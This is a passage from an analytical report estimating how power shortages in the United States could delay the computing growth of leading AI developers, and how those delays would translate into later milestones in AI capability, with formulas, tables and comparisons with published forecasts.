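The room to outbid others also shrinks as the leaders grow. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Suppose a power shortage then leaves the industry with 20% less computing than it wanted, and the two leaders still get everything they planned:

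| Leaders' share of planned computing | Cut that everyone else must accept |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 80% | 100% |

The leaders could plausibly avoid a 20% shortage by paying more, but to avoid an 80% shortage they would have to take every chip that anyone else was using. The five developers together are much closer to that limit because they already had nearly half of the total.

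### Customers compete with training

A developer short of power also has to decide which of its own work to cut. Demand from users appears to be growing faster than the capacity to serve them. Epoch AI calculates that the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold a year. Epoch AI warns that token counts are an imperfect measure of demand, partly because small models may account for much of the growth. It expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones if demand is outrunning supply.

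Anthropic has already had to ration computing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Most of the company's computing still went to training, research and internal use. It mostly chose not to cut research to serve more customers.

That choice is expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, so it earned almost $7 for each dollar of that computing. OpenAI commits money for data centers in stages as demand appears, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026), so lost sales can also reduce later computing.

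Suppose a developer uses a third of its computing for inference and loses 20% of the total. If it leaves inference uncut, computing for training and research falls by 30%. If it leaves training and research uncut, computing for inference falls by 60%. Developers will probably cut some of each and use smaller models to limit the effect on customers.

### Training over many sites

Splitting a training run across several sites lets a developer use more power than any single site could supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* presents a design for a 10 GW run. The design places data centers beside 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 km of optical fiber.

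Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of training data. The sites then combine their results and update all the copies before starting the next batch. Epoch AI assumes a very large model, with 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a run of about 100 days:

- The run needs about 1.8 million updates, which leaves around 4.8 seconds for each batch.
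- A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network.
- Sending the results brings the total to about 220 milliseconds per update, or less than 5% of the time spent on a batch.

At worst, the run would take five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Google researchers have since tested a method that needs much less communication, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Groups of chips train their own copies of a model and exchange pieces of those copies in the background. A central program merges the pieces once enough groups have sent theirs, so one slow or broken group doesn't stop the rest. The researchers found that the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

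Google DeepMind (2026) used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Relative to model size, that is 200 to 500 times less bandwidth than in Epoch AI's design. But the model was 6,000 times smaller than the one Epoch AI imagined, so the test doesn't prove that the method works at the frontier.

The method may also appeal to developers that have enough power in one place, because very large clusters break down often. The Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. The chips did useful work 40% of the time as a single group and 86% of the time when split into 16 groups.

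Developers still have reasons to prefer one campus. More sites mean more permits, more links that can fail and more complicated engineering. A future training method might also need chips to communicate faster than distant sites can. Epoch AI expects companies to link sites only when they can't get enough power at one. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, quoted by Lockwood in *Multicluster training*, thinks training across data centers is inevitable at large enough scale.

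Multi-site training helps with local power shortages much more than with a national one, because linking sites doesn't create electricity. Epoch AI's conclusion that power is unlikely to slow AI much follows if the problem is finding 10 GW in one place. The gas plants in Epoch AI's multi-site design have spare capacity because the grid needs them only when supply is tight. One in Maryland produces just 2% of what it could in a year. Data centers beside such plants would have to reduce their use at those times or bring their own generators, so they would draw on the same spare capacity as other flexible customers.

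### Building abroad

A developer can also put new chips in another country. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that a major project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They also modeled the financial return on a 100 MW data center in ten countries. The United States ranks second, but if its projects took a year longer, it would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

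In their model, a year's delay costs a US site about $550 million over its life, or $5.5 billion per gigawatt. That is much less than a year's revenue, which is nearly $24 billion per gigawatt in their figures, because a delay mostly postpones revenue. But it is more than the cost of doubling the site's electricity price, so developers that expect a long wait for US power have good reason to consider building abroad.

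Their ranking leaves out the war with Iran, which has damaged the UAE's appeal. If the conflict delayed projects there by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall to sixth. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the country in March 2026 (The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). In September, the UAE was reportedly replacing its planned 5 GW campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026).

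The first phase of that campus, Stargate UAE, is going ahead for OpenAI and its partners. Before the reported redesign, Epoch AI projected that it would reach 200 MW in December 2026 and 1 GW in January 2028. Even if the project meets those dates, 1 GW would cover only a sixth of the middle-case US gap for 2028. The UAE also has to build power plants for its data centers, because the full 5 GW campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now.

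To replace the 6 GW, other countries would need about 12% more AI capacity than they would otherwise have at the end of 2028, if half of the world's capacity is outside the United States. If the US share is closer to the 75% that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give for high-performance AI computing, other countries would need about 35% more. Even in the fastest countries, a project approved at the end of 2026 would open around the end of 2028, so building abroad can help much more by 2030 than by 2028.

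### When computing stays a fixed fraction below plan

The simplest shortage holds a developer to the same fraction of its planned computing at every date. Let f be that fraction and g the number of times the plan multiplies computing each year. The lag behind trend, meaning how long ago the plan passed the level the developer has now, is:

Lag in years = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction measures how far computing has fallen below the plan, and the bottom measures how much planned computing grows in a year. If planned computing quadruples every year, it doubles every six months, so a developer with half of its planned computing is six months behind.

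| Missing computing | Plan grows 4 times a year | Plan grows 3 times a year | Plan doubles each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 months | 1.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 20% | 1.9 months | 2.4 months | 3.9 months |
| 30% | 3.1 months | 3.9 months | 6.2 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 7.6 months | 12.0 months |

A given shortage causes a shorter delay when growth is fast, because the plan had called for the reduced amount only a short time earlier. A 20% shortage causes a delay of about two months at OpenAI's recent pace of growth, and four months if growth slows to a doubling each year.

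The computing a developer loses in a power shortage depends on which chips go without power. Suppose a developer wants 10 GW, half for this year's chips and half for chips two years old, and each year's chips do 40% more work per watt than the previous year's. If it is 2 GW short and can turn off old chips, it loses about 14% of its computing and falls 1.3 months behind a plan to quadruple computing every year. If the missing 2 GW was meant for a new building full of the latest chips, it loses 26% and falls 2.7 months behind. The larger loss seems more likely, since late power connections mostly affect new sites and older buildings may lack the cooling for new chips.

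### When power limits growth

Other shortages get worse each year. Suppose a developer planned to quadruple its computing annually but can get only enough power to double it.

| Time since the limit began | Planned computing | Actual computing | Lag behind trend | Delay in reaching the planned level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 16 | 4 | 12 months | 24 months |
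| 3 years | 64 | 8 | 18 months | 36 months |

After three years, the developer has 8 times its original computing. It had planned to reach that level after a year and a half, so it is 18 months behind trend. It had planned to have 64 times its original computing by the three-year mark. At its slower pace, it needs six years to get there, so it will reach that level 36 months late.

The two measures differ because they use different growth rates for the same gap. The lag is measured back along the plan, in which computing quadruples every year, while the delay is measured forward along the developer's actual path, in which it only doubles. The delay is ln(1/f) ÷ ln(h), where h is the actual yearly growth. When computing stays a fixed fraction below plan, h equals g and the two measures are the same.

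The two measures of delay differ most when growth almost stops. If a developer got no new power for a year and raised its computing by 40% just by replacing its chips, it would end the year only nine months behind trend. But if it kept growing at 40% a year, it would reach the level planned for that year more than three years late.

A forecast of how long a power shortage will delay frontier AI should give the delay in reaching a specific level of computing, because that is what people mean when they ask how much later something will happen. It should also include the rate at which computing grows after the shortage. If the limit in the table ended after three years and growth returned to four times a year, the developer would reach 64 after another 18 months. The lag is the delay that remains if growth returns immediately to the planned rate. Growth faster than planned would shorten that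 delay.

### Low, middle and high shortages

The next table applies both measures to the three cases for the national gap, assuming that a leading developer has all its sites in the United States and loses the same share of its computing as everyone else. The developer's planned computing quadruples each year through 2028 and then doubles each year.

Reported company targets point to a slowdown of this kind. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* describes an OpenAI memo with a target of 30 GW by 2030. If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027 and 30 GW at the end of 2030, and chips keep improving by 40% a year, its computing will grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year over those three years.

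| Case | Power wanted by US AI data centers | Power available | Lag behind trend | Delay in reaching the planned level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **End of 2028** | | | | |
| Low | 40 GW | 40 GW | None | None |
| Middle | 51 GW | 45 GW | 1 month | 3 months |
| High | 75 GW | 27 GW | 9 months | 16 months |
| **End of 2030** | | | | |
| Low | 65 GW | 65 GW | None | None |
| Middle | 114 GW | 81 GW | 6 months | 7 months |
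| High | 165 GW | 72 GW | 14 months | 13 months |

The delays are calculated by assuming that the available fraction changes steadily between 2028 and 2030 and that growth continues at the same rate after 2030. The delays for the 2028 level are longer than the lags because computing grows more slowly after 2028, so the missing part takes longer to make up. In the high case for 2030, the delay is slightly shorter than the lag because supply has started to catch up with the plan.

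The lag also depends on when planned growth slows. If planned growth falls to a doubling each year after 2027, as OpenAI's targets suggest, the lag at the end of 2028 rises from 1 month to 2 in the middle case and from 9 months to 15 in the high case.

OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid the middle-case delay for 2028 by outbidding other users. If they kept quadrupling their computing while the world's total tripled, they would want about 47% of that total by 2028. Assuming they wanted the same share of US computing, they could get everything they planned if other users accepted about 22% less than they wanted. In the high case, OpenAI and Anthropic would still lack about a quarter of their planned US computing even if every other user gave up all of theirs.

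## How a shortage of computing turns into a delay in AI capability

In the middle case for the national power gap, a leading US developer would reach its planned end-of-2028 computing level about three months late and its planned end-of-2030 level about seven months late. Its models may be delayed by less, because they also improve when researchers find better training methods. How much less depends on whether researchers can keep finding those methods with fewer chips.

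### From computing to time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 50% reliability. This length, measured in human working time, is the model's time horizon. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

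Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link time horizons to computing with four quantities:

- Y is the time horizon.
- C is the computing a developer uses for training.
- E is the computing it uses for experiments, in which researchers test new methods.
- A measures the quality of its algorithms, meaning its training methods. If A doubles, the developer gets the same result from half the training computing.

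They assume that the time horizon depends only on A × C, or "effective" training computing. Algorithms improve faster when researchers can run more experiments, but good ideas also become harder to find:

Yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run:

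Growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly multiple, so quadrupling counts as twice as much growth as doubling. If 1% more effective computing makes the time horizon γ% longer, then:

Growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's computing, C and E grow at the same rate, and the formula becomes:

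Growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing

Since γ and λ/β are constants, halving the growth of computing also halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The table uses these values.

| Yearly growth in | Computing quadruples | Computing doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training computing (C) | 4 times | 2 times |
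| Algorithms (A) | 3.7 times | 1.9 times |
| Effective computing (A × C) | 15 times | 3.9 times |
| Time horizon (Y) | 3.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Time for the horizon to double | 6.8 months | 13.5 months |

The left column is close to what happened from 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled about every seven months.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training computing. After they corrected for how efficiently developers had trained each model, a single value of γ explained about 95% of the variation within the families. But the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

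### A slowdown caused by money

Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's forecast of its computing costs through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, OpenAI's computing grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. By their formula, this slowdown means OpenAI's models would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

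The slowdown in this example comes from limits on money rather than power. The example may also be out of date, because OpenAI's annualized revenue has more than tripled since August 2025 and the company may now plan to spend more. It is still relevant to power shortages because it shows that harder milestones are delayed longer. The ability to do one-week tasks would arrive only about two years late, since the developer would make more of the progress toward it before growth slowed.

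If computing helps less at larger scale, the delays get longer. AI would then reach one-week tasks seven years late, because those tasks would need more computing and so fall further into the slow period. Whitfill and colleagues also released a web tool that converts any path of computing into time horizons, so a user could enter a path limited by power.

They assume that algorithmic progress depends on computing for experiments and not on labor, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers couldn't speed it up without more chips. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster on a fixed number of chips.

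### Shortages of 20% and 50%

If a developer plans to quadruple its computing every year but always has 20% less than planned, it is 1.9 months behind schedule. If it has 50% less, it is 6.0 months behind. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon of the developer's AI models eventually falls behind by the same number of months. About half of this delay appears immediately, because training runs are smaller. The rest builds up over the following months, as researchers miss discoveries they would have made with more experiments.

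Even a short delay can have a large effect on capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR data showing that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, by the date the developer had planned to have a model with a 40-hour time horizon, it would have one with a time horizon of about 29 hours after a 20% shortage of computing, or 15 hours after a 50% shortage.

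### If algorithms improve without more computing

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved by a factor of 3.5 a year. If they kept doing so despite the shortage, the developer would make up the missing computing sooner:

Delay in years = ln(1/f) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(a))

The formula for the lag in computing uses f, the fraction of planned computing available, and g, the planned yearly growth in computing. Adding a, the yearly improvement in algorithms, reduces the delay to 1.0 month for a 20% shortage and 3.2 months for a 50% shortage.

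The estimate of 3.5 times a year is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate of 10 times a year, which would reduce the delays to 0.7 and 2.3 months.

They also cite evidence that algorithmic progress depends on computing. For the first stage of training, one study found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm is useless until the developer has enough computing to use it. In that case, a developer short of computing would get no help from better algorithms, and the full delay of 1.9 or 6.0 months would appear immediately.

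But the same evidence has a more hopeful explanation. Developers expected to have more chips every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for methods that suit smaller runs.

AI progress also depends on researchers' labor, but accounting for it changes the estimated delay only slightly. In one version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, labor accounts for two-thirds of research effort and OpenAI's staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving the growth of computing then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. A 20% shortage would cause a delay of 1.7 months, and a 50% shortage a delay of 5.2 months.

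### If research needs computing for experiments

Researchers might be able to make up for missing experiments by designing the remaining ones more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for evidence of this in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing and staff from 2014 to 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries.

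Whitfill and Wu analyzed the data in two ways and got opposite results. When they counted computing directly, they found that developers used about 2.6% more of it per researcher for every 1% fall in its relative price, which suggests that computing and labor can easily replace each other. Because larger models also need larger experiments, they then counted how many experiments a developer could run near the size of its best model. On this measure they found essentially no substitution, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

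The data are too weak to decide between these answers. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every developer's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

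Even if experiments are essential, a power shortage may not reduce their number. A developer that cuts computing for training and experiments by the same proportion will train a smaller model, so each experiment near that model's size will need less computing. The developer could then run as many experiments as planned, and the delays would be close to the 1.0 and 3.2 months for the case where algorithms improve regardless of the shortage.

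A developer could also protect its final training runs and cut only experiments. If final runs take 10% of its research and development computing, a 20% shortage reduces computing for experiments by 22%, and a 50% shortage reduces it by 56%. Its next AI model would arrive on time, but in Whitfill and colleagues' model, later ones would be 1.1 months late with the 20% shortage and 3.4 months late with the 50% shortage. Epoch AI thinks developers could keep growing their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, even if total computing grew more slowly, by giving those runs a larger share of it.

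### If AI does the research

Once AI can do most research tasks, a developer with half as many chips can run only half as many AI researchers. This may slow progress by less than half. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the pace of progress as proportional to the square root of research computing. In this model, a 20% shortage slows progress by 11%, and a 50% shortage slows it by 29%.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a similar model, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, if computing didn't grow, a developer with half its planned research computing would take √2 times as long to reach every level of capability and would finish an 18-month plan 7.5 months late.

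Growth in computing shortens the delay because the developer has more chips by the time it reaches later levels. If planned computing doubles every six months, the 18-month plan finishes 1.3 months late with a 20% shortage and 4.1 months late with a 50% shortage.

That calculation assumes that the shortage begins when AI takes over the research. Suppose instead that the shortage began earlier and had already put the developer 6.0 months behind. When AI took over, the developer would have as much computing as it had planned for that stage, so it would lose no more time and would finish 6.0 months late.

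The table shows the delays for a developer that plans to quadruple its computing each year, assuming that a shortage cuts computing for research and for customers by the same percentage. The delays would be longer if the developer protected customers from the cut.

| Assumption | 20% shortage | 50% shortage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms depend on computing for experiments | 1.9 months | 6.0 months |
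| They also depend on staff, who keep growing in number | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |
| The developer protects final training runs | 1.1 months | 3.4 months |
| Algorithms improve 3.5 times a year regardless | 1.0 month | 3.2 months |
| Algorithms improve 10 times a year regardless | 0.7 months | 2.3 months |
| AI does the research, and the shortage starts with an 18-month plan | 1.3 months | 4.1 months |

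If planned computing only doubles each year, the delays in the top row rise to 3.9 and 12 months. If algorithms still improve 3.5-fold each year, those delays fall to 1.4 and 4.3 months. Better algorithms therefore shorten the delays most when computing grows slowly.

### Whether AI research will speed itself up

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The index combines many tests into one score of AI capability.

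Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, made them about four times as productive. The index had risen about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, so 9% may be too high as well. But they think the gain per point is increasing, so it could pass 15% later.

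Tadepalli is less skeptical. In his model, self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to do more research tasks and to do each one with less computing. Both improved fast enough in 49% of his simulations. He warns that 49% isn't the probability that the acceleration will happen, because his inputs are uncertain and come from past AI development. His model also leaves out the computing used for training and experiments, which a power shortage would reduce.

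If research does speed up, each month of delay will mean a larger loss of capability. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, research with the same computing becomes ten times as fast between the time AI first automates machine learning engineering and the time it surpasses human scientists in every field. The models of two developers four months apart could then differ much more in capability than they would today.

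### Why the date of a milestone matters

A shortage in 2029 can't delay a milestone that a developer reaches in 2028. Recent measurements suggest that developers will reach some important milestones before the largest power shortages.

The 131-day doubling time since 2023 is much shorter than METR's average of 196 days for 2019–2025. Going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about 11.3 doublings. At 196 days per doubling, models would reach that level in the spring of 2029, which matches Whitfill and colleagues' original trend. At 131 days, they would reach it in the spring of 2027. METR's range for the faster trend goes up to 161 days, which would move the date to early 2028.

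Whitfill and colleagues derived a slowdown from OpenAI's spending forecast. If the faster trend continues, models would be able to do one-month tasks before that slowdown begins. The four-year delay they projected for that milestone would disappear, though harder milestones could still be delayed.

These measurements have serious limits. They cover software and research tasks, and Tadepalli counts only 96 tasks with timed human attempts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that the longer tasks tended to have more skilled human testers. METR's method can give a model a shorter time horizon after the model improves on some tasks. Longer tasks are also much more expensive to build and time, so METR may be unable to measure the abilities that matter most. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* fits other statistical models to METR's data and criticizes METR's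 chart.

A power shortage can do little to delay a milestone in early 2027. Large data centers take so long to build that most of those opening in 2027 are already under construction. The middle case has about 5 GW to spare in 2026 and doesn't reach a 6 GW shortage until the end of 2028. Developers also need months to train, test and release a model, so chips missing in late 2028 would mostly affect models due in 2029.

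The table shows how long the middle and high power cases would delay AI capability for a developer that shares the shortage equally with everyone else. Each row gives the delay in reaching the capability the developer planned to have on that row's date. Planned computing quadruples each year through 2028 and doubles each year after that.

| Power case | Planned date | Delay if algorithms depend on computing | Delay if they improve 3.5 times a year regardless |
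| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | End of 2028 | 3 months | 1 month |
| Middle | End of 2030 | 7 months | 2 months |
| High | End of 2028 | 16 months | 6 months |
| High | End of 2030 | 13 months | 5 months |

The column in which algorithms depend on computing probably overstates the delays for 2028, because it assumes that the missed experiments have already had their full effect, when the shortage would still be recent. OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid some of these delays by outbidding other users. But a shortage can also limit how widely people use a trained model, because every copy needs power to run.

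### How the delays compare with forecasts

The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, forecasts when AI will fully automate coding. It defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Over three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That shift is larger than any middle-case delay from power shortages.

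A calculation from the August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project shows how sensitive such dates are to the assumed doubling time. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes coders twice as productive and that it will be able to replace them when it makes them 20 times as productive. The gain, which is the multiple minus one, would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19. If it doubles every five months, it will reach 19 in about 21 months, around May 2028. If it doubles every six months, it will take about four months longer. A 20% computing shortage adds less delay than that under any assumption for a developer that plans to quadruple its computing each year.

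The group got similar dates whether it used coding productivity, time horizons or company revenue to set the level of AI needed. Kokotajlo says this makes him somewhat more confident. But all three methods use the same underlying model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Other forecasts vary far more than the estimated delays from power:

- Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, puts a 60% chance on fully automated coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.
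- In December 2025 Eli Lifland, also of the group, had a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance of an earlier date than mid-2027 and a 10% chance of a later one than 2085. He has since moved to earlier dates.
- Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028.
- In a 2023 survey, the median forecast of AI academics for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

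These forecasts concern different milestones, so they can't be averaged. A delay of a few months would be hard to detect among them, but it could matter a great deal to a developer whose rivals had enough power.

### How forecasts account for power

The AI Futures model includes computing for training and experiments, as well as AI's growing help with research. Its December 2025 description lists energy, chip production, investment and recruiting as limits that could slow growth. Slower growth in computing and staff made the median date for a superhuman coder about a year later than in the group's earlier model, and accounting for experiments added about another year.

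The AI Futures Project also assumes that computing and staff will grow more slowly in later years, so its dates may already include some delay from power, and adding the full power delay could count part of it twice. But the August forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically possible, so they leave out political delays such as a state's decision to stop approving data centers. The group had not updated its computing inputs since December 2025, and Halstead has since become more optimistic about spending on data centers.

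The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to accounting for power directly. It cites forecasts that supplies of energy, chips and data could support a 125-fold increase in the computing used for the largest training runs by 2030. If that growth takes four years, it averages about 3.3 times a year, somewhat below the fourfold pace developers have recently achieved. After four years at the slower pace, a developer would have about half as much computing as it would with fourfold growth. It would be about six months behind the faster trend if progress in algorithms depended on computing, and about three months behind if algorithms kept improving 3.5 times a year regardless.
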